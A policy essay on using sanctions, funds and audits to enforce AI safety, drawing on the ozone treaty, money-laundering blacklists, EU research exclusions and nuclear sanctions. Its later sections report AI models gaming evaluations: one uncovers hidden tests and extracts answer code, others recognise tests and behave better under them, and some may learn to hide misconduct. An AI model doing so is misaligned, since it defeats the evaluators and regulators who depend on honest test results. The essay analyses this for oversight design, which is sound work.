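The ozone treaty relies mainly on governments to report their own production, and for several years these reports failed to reveal a large breach. CFC-11 was a common ingredient in insulating foam until legal production ended in 2010. In May 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that its global decline had slowed after 2012 (Science News, *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, 2019). Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily explain the slowdown, so somebody was probably making the chemical again.

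*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) identified one of the sources. In air samples from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and from the Japanese island of Hateruma, CFC-11 levels jumped when the wind brought polluted air from the mainland. The scientists used computer models of the weather to work out where that air had been and how much CFC-11 it must have picked up. They concluded that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

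The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had contacted Chinese foam makers. Eighteen companies in ten provinces told its investigators that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. According to the German science news service idw, Chinese officials confirmed that inspectors had found the chemical, but in far smaller amounts than the air samples implied. The officials reported arrests and seizures, and said they had demolished production facilities.

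Emissions then fell quickly. By 2019 the global total was back to its 2008–2012 average, and eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the decline, according to Science News' *A drop in CFC emissions puts the hole in the ozone layer*. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, estimate that up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 remained in the region, probably because of the new production. This is about 16 times the extra amount emitted each year between 2014 and 2017. Even so, they think the world avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because the scientists raised the alarm in time and China acted.

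The other members did not ban trade with China. Publicity was enough, probably because China's government had little to gain from defending small foam factories that were breaking its own law. It might have responded differently if the scientists had traced the gas to a project it considered vital to national security.

The case also shows that money alone does not guarantee compliance. In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production, but some producers later found it profitable to start again. Eastern China accounted for only about half of the global increase, and scientists never fully located the rest because few monitoring stations cover the other likely regions. EIA (2025) argues that the affair exposed weaknesses in the treaty's institutions that could also hamper its newer work to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, the powerful greenhouse gases that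 replaced many CFCs.

### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, but it has no fund and cannot ban trade. GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* explains that the G7 countries founded it in Paris in 1989 because they feared that drug money was endangering the banking system, and that they added terrorist financing to its work after the attacks of September 2001. Its 40 standards, which it calls recommendations, require countries, for example, to make money laundering a crime and to make sure banks know who their customers are.

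Teams of experts from other countries assess each government against these standards. If they find serious gaps, the FATF can put the country on its "grey list" and agree a plan with deadlines. A country stays on the list until it completes the plan and inspectors visit to confirm the changes. The FATF also has a blacklist for the most dangerous cases, which in October 2025 were Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. The FATF asks its members to make their banks check business with these countries more carefully, and in the worst cases to restrict it.

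Julia Morse, a political scientist, argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that private banks and investors do most of the punishing. A large international bank might earn $200,000 a year by handling payments for a small bank abroad. If the small bank's country is blacklisted and the extra checks cost $250,000, the large bank will probably close the account without any government ordering it to. Businesses in the blacklisted country then find it harder to borrow or to pay foreign suppliers, and they complain to their ministers.

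Morse compared when countries passed laws against terrorist financing. Countries the FATF had listed were more likely to adopt laws that met its standard, and the effect was stronger in those that depended more on international finance. This fits her explanation, since a government whose banks have few foreign partners has less to lose from being listed.

Researchers disagree about how much money leaves listed countries. A 2016 study by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used records of international bank transfers and found that countries on the grey list received up to 10 per cent fewer payments. A 2021 working paper from the International Monetary Fund estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of national output. But *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) reports preliminary results that cast doubt on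 the market explanation, and says that earlier studies do too.

The laws could have changed even if little money flowed out, because ministers may fear losing it, dislike being listed alongside North Korea, or respond to pressure from other governments. Which of these motives matters is important for AI, because a public list of countries with weak safety rules would work through markets only if customers and investors avoided AI from those countries, and many would not if it were cheaper or better.

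Laws that are not applied also do little to stop money laundering. The FATF's own review in 2022 found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its standards, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many were still poor at applying them. About half had the laws needed to find out who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent were doing this effectively. In 2013 the FATF had begun to grade countries on results as well as laws, so it was already aware of the problem.

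Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms follow the rules. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), they posed as consultants and wrote to more than 3,700 firms in over 180 countries that set up companies for clients, asking each for a company whose owner would stay hidden. Firms in tax havens were stricter about identification than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Several of those havens had been on the FATF's first blacklist in 2000, so outside pressure may have changed firms' behaviour there as well as the law.

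The United States never faced that pressure. In 2016 the FATF's assessors gave it the lowest grade for its rules on company ownership, but the FATF did not list it. Congress passed a law in 2021 that made companies report their owners, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF also did not blacklist Russia, despite repeated requests from Ukraine, though it suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine. The lists have mostly worked on small and medium-sized economies that need foreign banks, and neither of the two leading AI powers fits that description.

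### Switzerland's return to European research

The EU has twice restricted Swiss access to its research programmes over disputes unrelated to science. In February 2014 Swiss voters backed limits on immigration, and their government then declined to sign an agreement that would have let Croatians work freely in Switzerland. In response, the EU reduced Switzerland to partial membership of its research programme. Switzerland ratified the Croatian agreement in December 2016 and regained full access the following month.

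The second dispute lasted longer. In May 2021 Switzerland ended talks on a treaty that would have governed much of its relationship with the EU. The EU then treated Switzerland as an outsider in Horizon Europe. Informat.ro reports that Swiss researchers could still take part in many projects, but the Swiss government had to pay for their participation, and they could not lead an international team. They also could not use a grant from the European Research Council, the EU's most prestigious funder of individual scientists, at a Swiss university.

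Switzerland could easily afford to replace the money, because its parliament had already set aside about 6 billion francs for taking part in the EU's programmes. It could not buy the chance to compete against the best scientists in Europe or the right to choose a project's partners, and Swiss universities complained most about losing these.

Negotiations resumed in 2024. Swissinfo's *Switzerland provisionally signs agreement on EU programmes* reports that a transitional arrangement let Swiss researchers apply to nearly all Horizon Europe calls from the start of 2025. Switzerland and the EU signed an agreement on 10 November 2025 that restored Swiss membership from the beginning of that year, according to *Status update* (2025) from SERI, the Swiss ministry responsible for research. Switzerland pays a compulsory contribution, and its scientists again receive grants directly from the European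 Commission.

The research agreement was part of a larger package, in which Switzerland agreed to keep up with EU law in several areas of trade, accept a procedure for settling disputes and pay more towards poorer EU members. EUbusiness' *Switzerland joins EU research programmes* notes that both sides still had to ratify the package when the research agreement took effect. The EU therefore restored access in return for commitments that Swiss voters could still reject. Exclusion gave Swiss universities a strong reason to lobby for a deal, but Switzerland also wanted better access to the EU's electricity and other markets, so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to exclusion from research.

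### Hungary's trust universities

In 2021 Viktor Orbán's government transferred many Hungarian universities to public-interest trusts. The trusts' boards included politicians and others close to the government, and members could serve for life. The EU saw a risk that the trusts would misuse European money.

On 15 December 2022 the Council of the EU adopted *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2506* (2022), which froze about €6.3 billion of regional funding for Hungary and stopped the EU from signing new grants with Hungarian trusts or the universities they run. The European Commission's *Joint statement by Commissioners Hahn and Gabriel* (2023) explains that these universities could still apply to Horizon Europe and be evaluated, but could not receive an award while the ban lasted. Grants they had already signed could continue, and universities not run by the trusts were free to take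 part.

The ban's effects went beyond its legal terms. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, interviewed academics at Corvinus University in Budapest after the April 2026 election. Ágnes Szunomár had contributed to a proposal that needed a central European expert on China, but the other partners dropped her because they thought her university would weaken their application. Gergely Kováts said that researchers at universities outside the ban also lost work, because foreign partners were unsure which institutions it covered. Most Horizon Europe proposals fail anyway, so a team has little reason to take an extra risk on one partner.

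Hungary tried to replace what its universities had lost. It set up a national scheme for student exchanges and a guarantee fund, described in UKRO's *Horizon Europe Guarantee Fund for Hungarian Universities*, to cover the universities' share of European projects. One institute encouraged its staff to publish with colleagues in Kazakhstan or Mongolia instead. But the national money was uncertain, particularly in the social sciences, and many foreign teams preferred other partners. Young researchers probably suffered most, since they had not yet built their own contacts.

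For more than three years the ban did not persuade Orbán's government, which had caused the problem, to fix it. The government did change the law on the trusts, but in December 2024 the Commission judged that the amendments still left a risk of conflicts of interest, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*. Kováts thinks the government found the ban useful because it could blame Brussels and mobilise its supporters.

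Voters then replaced the government, and Péter Magyar took office in May 2026. He quickly agreed a plan with the Commission to release €16.4 billion in frozen funds. The deal excluded Horizon Europe because the Commission expected Hungary to phase out the trusts first. Times Higher Education's *Hungary begins revamping university boards to unlock EU funding* reports that the education ministry invited applications for new boards that summer, with university senates helping to assess the candidates. The government also amended more than 100 laws, gave more power to its anti-corruption authority and joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office.

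On 13 October the Hungarian government announced that the EU's member states had lifted the measures. According to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026), the universities could rejoin the programmes in spring 2027. Most of the remaining €2.1 billion of frozen regional money was permanently lost, because EU rules cancel commitments left unused for too long. Zoltán Tanács, the science minister, said exclusion from Horizon Europe had done enormous damage. He also hopes to create several hundred new professorships in AI with foreign partners, according to Világgazdaság's *Magyarország újra csatlakozik a legfontosabb EU-s kutatásokhoz* (2026).

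The prospect of recovering the money gave the new government a good reason to act fast. It is unclear whether the freeze also helped it win the election, since Hungarians had many other reasons to vote for change. The effect of the research ban is even less clear, because it was worth far less than the other frozen funds. The ban mostly hurt scientists who had no power over the boards. If a future AI fund excludes all of a country's researchers because of what its government or leading company has done, it will also punish the wrong people, including some who might have worked on safety.

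### The nuclear programmes that nobody started

Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that governments that fear sanctions tend not to start a nuclear weapons programme. Sanctions against these programmes have a poor reputation because Pakistan and North Korea both built a bomb in spite of them. In Miller's view, such cases give the wrong impression because they leave out the governments that were deterred.

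In 1976 and 1977 the US Congress passed laws to cut off aid to countries that traded in the most dangerous nuclear technology without accepting strict inspection. Other governments then knew in advance that they might lose American aid if they pursued a weapons programme. According to Brown University's profile of Nicholas Miller's research, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so afterwards. Countries that depended more on the United States were more likely to hold back. South Korea and Taiwan had powerful enemies and had already begun work, but they relied on American protection and gave up their programmes.

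The governments that went ahead with a bomb were mostly those that traded little with the United States and did not rely on it for defence, so sanctions had the least effect on the countries that received them. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb. Fifteen depend on the United States and drop the idea when they learn of the penalty. The other five go ahead, and sanctions later persuade one of them to stop. Counting only the sanctions that were imposed gives one success in five, or 20 per cent. If the threat stopped the other 15, the true success rate is 16 in 20, or 80 per cent.

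That assumption is the weak point, because nobody can observe a programme that did not begin. If only five of the 15 were ever serious about starting one, the true rate is six in ten. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, and American security guarantees could also explain some of the decline. Miller's best evidence is that restraint varies with dependence on the United States, as his theory predicts, but dependent countries also tend to be allies that feel protected. In ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, a set of reviews of his later book, Julia MacDonald judges that a significant body of evidence supports him on sanctions.

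A threat also has to be believable. The United States cut aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979, but restored it two years later because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. It cut aid again in 1990, and Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998. The United States could just as easily drop a sanction on unsafe AI research if it needed the offender's help with something else.

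Incentives sometimes achieved what sanctions alone could not. Millar, Lopez and colleagues write in *From Crisis to Opportunity* (2020) that policy towards North Korea had limited success when it included economic and political incentives. Under a 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

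A government will not give up something valuable if it expects the sanctions to continue anyway. Miller (2019) therefore recommends making relief quick and substantial once a country has agreed to limits. He also suggests that governments put nuclear weapons ahead of their other quarrels with the country, even if this means lifting some sanctions imposed for different reasons. China would want similar assurances before accepting safety conditions in return for chips.

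### The dispute over success rates

Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about how often sanctions work. The best-known survey is by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. They scored each case on how far the target did what the sanctioning states wanted and how much the sanctions contributed to that result. In their 1990 edition, they counted 40 successes in 115 cases, or about 34 per cent. The rate for sanctions imposed after 1973 was 24 per cent.

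In 1997 Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes reported among 115 sanctions cases and accepted five, a success rate of about 4 per cent across all the cases. In his view, military force had settled 18 of the other 35, and in eight the target had never given in. He classed six as trade disputes rather than attempts to change a country's political behaviour, and found three too unclear to count.

Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions could replace force, while she and her colleagues were asking whether sanctions helped. If a blockade and an army together make a government surrender, Pape does not count the sanctions as a success, but Elliott and her colleagues may. Both questions are reasonable, but the second is more useful for AI, because governments would almost certainly combine sanctions with diplomacy and offers of access.

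We can learn little from either figure about threats, which Miller expects to have most of the effect. Even if sanctions fail 96 per cent of the time once in place, the threat of them could still deter many governments. In the survey's 2007 edition, sanctions with modest demands succeeded about half the time, compared with less than a third for more ambitious ones. Sanctions should therefore be more likely to get a country to publish its safety tests than to stop training powerful models.

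### How AI compares

Substitutes for CFCs helped the ozone treaty by making it cheap for companies to comply. Excluding Switzerland had less effect because the country could replace the money it lost. A sanction works best when the target can easily replace what it must give up but not what others withhold.

The situation is nearly the reverse for AI. A developer that must delay a model for safety tests has nothing equally profitable to sell in the meantime, whereas DuPont could sell a different gas. An excluded country can make up for some of the missing chips by producing its own, smuggling them or improving its algorithms. Research grants could help if they led to safety tests that took days instead of months. This would lower the cost of compliance, much as the Multilateral Fund did.

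A coalition on AI safety would also have less leverage than the ozone treaty or the FATF had. The treaty's founders accounted for most of the world's CFC use, and the FATF's founders controlled the main financial centres. An AI coalition without the United States or China, even one led by the other, would be trying to exclude a country with more computing power than most or all of its members.

Miller's findings suggest that sanctions are more promising as a way to deter work that nobody has begun. The leading companies already have large AI programmes and would be as hard to stop as Pakistan's bomb makers. A middle-sized country that depends on American chips and protection and is still deciding whether to build a frontier laboratory is more like South Korea in the 1970s. The middle powers' plan to fix penalties in advance would also be most likely to succeed with research that nobody has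 yet attempted.

| Regime | Number of suppliers | Can the target cheaply replace the forbidden activity? | Can it replace what others withhold? | How easily can others detect a breach? | Strength of the excluded party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | A few large chemical companies | Yes, for most uses within a few years | Partly, by making its own CFCs, but it loses export markets | Fairly easily, because the gas stays in the air for decades, though finding the source can take years | Mostly weak compared with the founders |
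| Money-laundering lists | Many banks, which depend on a few financial centres | Partly; new laws are cheap but enforcing them is not | With difficulty, unless the economy is large or already isolated | Easily for missing laws, with difficulty for poor enforcement | Mostly small and medium-sized economies |
| EU research money | One main funder | Yes, if the government is willing to give up control or sign a treaty | The money, if the state is rich; the partners and prestige, hardly at all | Easily, since laws and board appointments are public | Switzerland was rich; Hungary relied heavily on EU funds |
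| Nuclear sanctions | The United States for aid and protection; about a dozen makers of reactor fuel | Only if allies protect it | Not if it depends on the United States; more easily if it is isolated | Fairly well for reactors, poorly for some secret enrichment plants | Dependent countries mostly gave way; isolated ones often did not |
| AI research | One to three companies at many stages of chip production | Not yet, because safety tests cost time in a race | Partly, with weaker chips, smuggling and better algorithms | Fairly well for large data centres, poorly for skipped tests and models kept in-house | Very strong if it is the United States or China; otherwise mostly dependent on one of them |

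## Can compliance be measured well enough to reward it or punish its absence?

Air samples exposed illegal CFC-11 production in China, but no such sample will show that an AI developer cut its safety tests short. A fund still has to know what its money paid for, and a regulator has to prove that a company broke a rule. If the regulator can't prove it, the chance of a fine is close to zero, so the size of the fine hardly matters.

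### What officials can count

Officials can count chips, training calculations, money spent on safety and reports filed. They would rather know whether a system is safe.

Computing power is the best of the countable measures. Scholefield and colleagues explain that it is physical, comes from a concentrated supply chain and tends to rise with a model's abilities. But better methods weaken that link. If they halve the computing a given ability requires each year, after two years a model just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations can do what once took 4 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler, whom the review cites, suggest revising such limits as often as every couple of months. The treaty proposals in the review set their lowest limits from 10^21 to 10^25, a ten-thousandfold range, which suggests that nobody is sure where the danger starts. Computing power also doesn't measure how careful a company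 is, since a reckless one may use the same number of chips.

Paperwork is even easier to count, but also much easier to inflate. Suppose a fund pays a developer $50,000 for each report on an attempt to make its model misbehave. The developer's testers have 200 working days. A routine report takes them two days, while an investigation deep enough to find a hidden danger takes 40. The developer can earn $5 million from 100 routine reports or $250,000 from five deep investigations, so the fund will receive many routine reports and learn very little from them.

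The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer pays more for the tasks it can measure, people neglect the ones it can't, so a fixed wage may work better than a bonus. For a safety fund, this favours ordinary grants to good teams over payment per result.

Britain's AI institute said in 2024 that testing an AI system itself could not yet certify it as safe. Righetti, another researcher in the review, argues that officials can learn more from a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge than from a high one. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses will hardly help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that scores well may still be useless to an amateur in a laboratory. He wants tests that would convince a sceptical minister, such as a randomised trial of what non-experts can do with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead make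 developers prove that their models are safe.

While tests are this weak, the outcome in most cases depends on who has the burden of proof. A law will stop very few models if officials must first prove them dangerous, but nearly all if developers must first prove them safe.

### Three scores for one model

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had trouble measuring even the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the usual method. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time.

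GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's result for the model depends almost entirely on how it treats such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
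|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's normal rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Finding hidden source code takes skill that would be useful to a criminal, but it is not the skill the task should measure. If a law required a licence for models with a time horizon above 50 hours, OpenAI would cite the first figure, the regulator would cite the last, and a judge would have to decide what counts as cheating.

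METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A regulator that reasoned the same way would rely on figures from the company it regulates.

### Models that recognise a test

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. Other models can tell tests from ordinary use fairly well. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models records from both. Given one record of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

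A model's ability to recognise tests can make its score almost worthless. If a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary cases, but recognises four in five tests and behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only 2 per cent of tests.

Volkswagen's engineers produced the same effect on purpose. In 2015 American regulators revealed that the company's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust there. AI regulators will likewise need evidence from ordinary use, because a model may behave better under test even if its developer didn't plan it.

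METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed the model's misconduct, since a company that catches small deceptions should also catch larger ones. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, because the models might have learned to hide it. A fund that paid developers for a fall in detected misconduct might therefore be paying for models that hide it.

### How to pay an auditor

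Governments will probably leave much of the testing to private auditors. A thorough auditor must hire scarce experts and develop new tests, while a careless one can collect the same fee for reading documents. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model of Han and colleagues to study how a government should pay auditors when it cannot tell thorough ones from careless ones.

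In the main example, a thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time and slows it to half the speed of a safe one. A careless auditor never catches an unsafe company. Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how careful to be. Thorough auditing costs one unit more than careless auditing, and we can call that unit $1 million.

Paying auditors only for catches doesn't keep them thorough for long. If the government pays $3 million per catch, a thorough auditor can expect 0.6 × $3 million, or $1.8 million, from a reckless company, which leaves a profit of $800,000 after the $1 million cost of good tests. But companies with thorough auditors soon learn to be careful. The auditor then has nobody to catch and loses the $1 million, so it stops investing in good tests, and the companies go back to cutting corners. In the simulations, which used a smaller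 payment, rewards for catches had almost no effect on safety.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back if the government later finds an unsafe company that the auditor missed. With a payment of $1.2 million, a thorough auditor with careful clients earns $200,000 after the extra cost of being thorough. A careless auditor's clients cut corners and the government finds out, so the auditor earns nothing. Auditors therefore earn more by being thorough as long as the payment is larger than the extra cost. If the payment is much larger, auditors also slow down companies whose haste does little harm.

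The weak point is that the government has to discover what the auditor missed. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need strong monitoring of its own. The published version of *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024) also finds that the payments do less good with about ten AI companies than with 50, and only a few companies train frontier models.

A government could check auditors by sending a second team to a sample of companies without showing it the first team's findings. If the second team finds 15 serious faults and the first auditor reported 10 of them, the first auditor is probably catching about two-thirds of serious faults. That estimate will be too high if both teams miss the same difficult faults.

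There is good evidence from pollution control that changing how auditors are paid can make them more honest. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that audited their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 on an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. However, auditors in Gujarat could measure emissions with a probe in the chimney, and AI auditors have no measurement as dependable.

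### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois has largely adopted the system that the Gujarat experiment improved on. Its law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first in the United States to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year.

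The developer pays the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor can have no other financial interest in the company. But a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the next year, and Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to auditors who judge them favorably.

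Access is better, because the auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* gives the developer 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and the developer sends the same redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still black out trade secrets and security details.

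The audit's main limitation is that it checks compliance with the law, which includes following the developer's own safety framework. The developer writes that framework and chooses the thresholds at which it will act. Because the state can fine it up to $1 million for a first breach and $3 million for each later one, a developer that promises less runs less risk of a fine. The audit should expose a developer that claims to run tests and doesn't, but a developer could keep all its promises, pass the audit and still build a dangerous model.

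Illinois could fix part of this with few administrative changes. It already charges large developers for the cost of running the law, and it could use a similar charge to pay auditors that the state selects.

California has begun by regulating the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, CIO Dive reports. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the first creates a public registry by January 2029, after which only registered auditors can sell or conduct covered audits. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but legislators weakened the rule, which now forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit. Frontier developers pay so well that the hope of a job at one could influence an auditor more than the audit fee.

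The second bill, SB 813, requires a state agency to set rules for independent organisations that assess the risks of AI models, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. Neither bill appears to require frontier developers to hire auditors. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would go further by having federally licensed organisations audit the large developers.

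### Evaluators inside companies and in government

METR's report helps explain the appeal of letting outside evaluators work inside a company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do. An evaluator needs deep access to the company's internal systems to find out whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, and the usual test before release does not provide that access.

A 2025 experiment also suggests that access matters. Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, and it failed.

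Evaluators also need to be free to publish. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and shared information about internal incidents. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and let OpenAI review its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information, so the public should not treat the work as formal oversight. An embedded evaluator will see more secrets and may have to accept similar terms.

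Government institutes are less dependent on companies for money. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies that mainly test advanced models and have no regulatory powers. They therefore need good relations with developers to get access, which may affect their impartiality. The American institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million for 2024 and 2025. The EU's AI Office does similar work but can demand access by law.

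These institutes and their counterparts elsewhere formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Scholefield and colleagues propose letting such a network pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable. The network would first need test results that are harder for a developer to dispute than a time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours, so common testing methods are probably more urgent than giving it that power.

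| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | Access | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, by law | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions |
| California's registered auditors, from 2029 | Whoever commissions the audit | The registry grants none | The audited company receives the report |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly METR's donors | What OpenAI agreed to provide | The public, after OpenAI's review |
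| Embedded evaluators, promised in 2026 | Depends on each company's terms | Depends on each company's terms | Depends on each company's terms |
| National AI institutes | Taxpayers | Mostly what developers agree to; the EU's AI Office can demand it | The government, and the public when the institute publishes |

Apollo Research, which itself tests models, warns in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* that audits can create false confidence and that developers may prepare for the audit instead of making the system safer. It argues that regulators should back auditors' recommendations with legal authority.

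### A prize for a safe model

A fund might offer $50 million to any developer whose model refuses at least 95 per cent of dangerous requests in a test. A model that refuses every request would qualify, so the test must also include harmless requests and require useful answers to them. If the test requests are public, a developer can train its model on them. The model will then refuse the dangerous requests in the test but may be no safer with new ones.

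Even if the fund keeps its questions secret, a model may still pass by luck. If the pass mark is 95 out of 100, a model that refuses 90 per cent of dangerous requests has about a 6 per cent chance of reaching it. If its developer enters 20 slightly different versions, each tested on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 70 per cent. With 1,000 questions and a single entry, the model's chance of reaching 95 per cent is less than one in a million.

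The developer might also enter a model that differs from the one it sells. In April 2025 Meta ranked high on a public chatbot leaderboard with an experimental version of Llama 4 rather than the one it had released. The fund could avoid this by buying access anonymously, as an ordinary customer. That would also make the test a little harder to recognise, especially if the questions resembled real conversations.

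Models can also cheat on tests. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, Buntz (2026) reports that the model set a record in June 2026 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical computer work, and that OpenAI admitted in its documentation that the model sometimes cheated on tasks. This doesn't mean the record was dishonest, but if a prize depended on such a score, the judges would have to read what the model did, and they should keep the answers on a computer it cannot reach.

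Delayed payment would make most of these tricks less profitable. Suppose real safety work costs a developer $30 million, while gaming the test costs $5 million. If the fund pays $50 million at once, an honest developer makes $20 million and a dishonest one makes $45 million. Now suppose the fund pays $10 million at once and the rest after two years, provided that nobody has found a serious failure. Gaming the test is then less profitable than real safety work only if the chance of exposure is above 62.5 per cent. The delay would be harder on a small developer, which might need the money sooner.

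The fund could raise the chance of exposure by paying outsiders for failures they find. *How Governments Can Leverage AI Safety Bounties* (Basilowski, 2024) proposes such payments as a supplement to audits, based on those that software companies already make for security flaws. If 50 people search independently and each has a 3 per cent chance of finding a particular failure, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one will find it, which is enough to make gaming the test unprofitable.

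Bova and colleagues' warning about rewards for catches applies here too. Searchers may exaggerate what they find, or lose interest as failures become rare. The fund would therefore have to confirm each claim, and it should pay a few teams a fixed fee to keep looking even when they find nothing.

The fund also has to be careful about penalizing failures that a developer reports itself. If every report costs the developer $40 million, the fund will receive very few. American aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. The fund could similarly let a developer keep the prize if it promptly reports a failure and fixes it, and withhold the money if an outsider finds the failure first.
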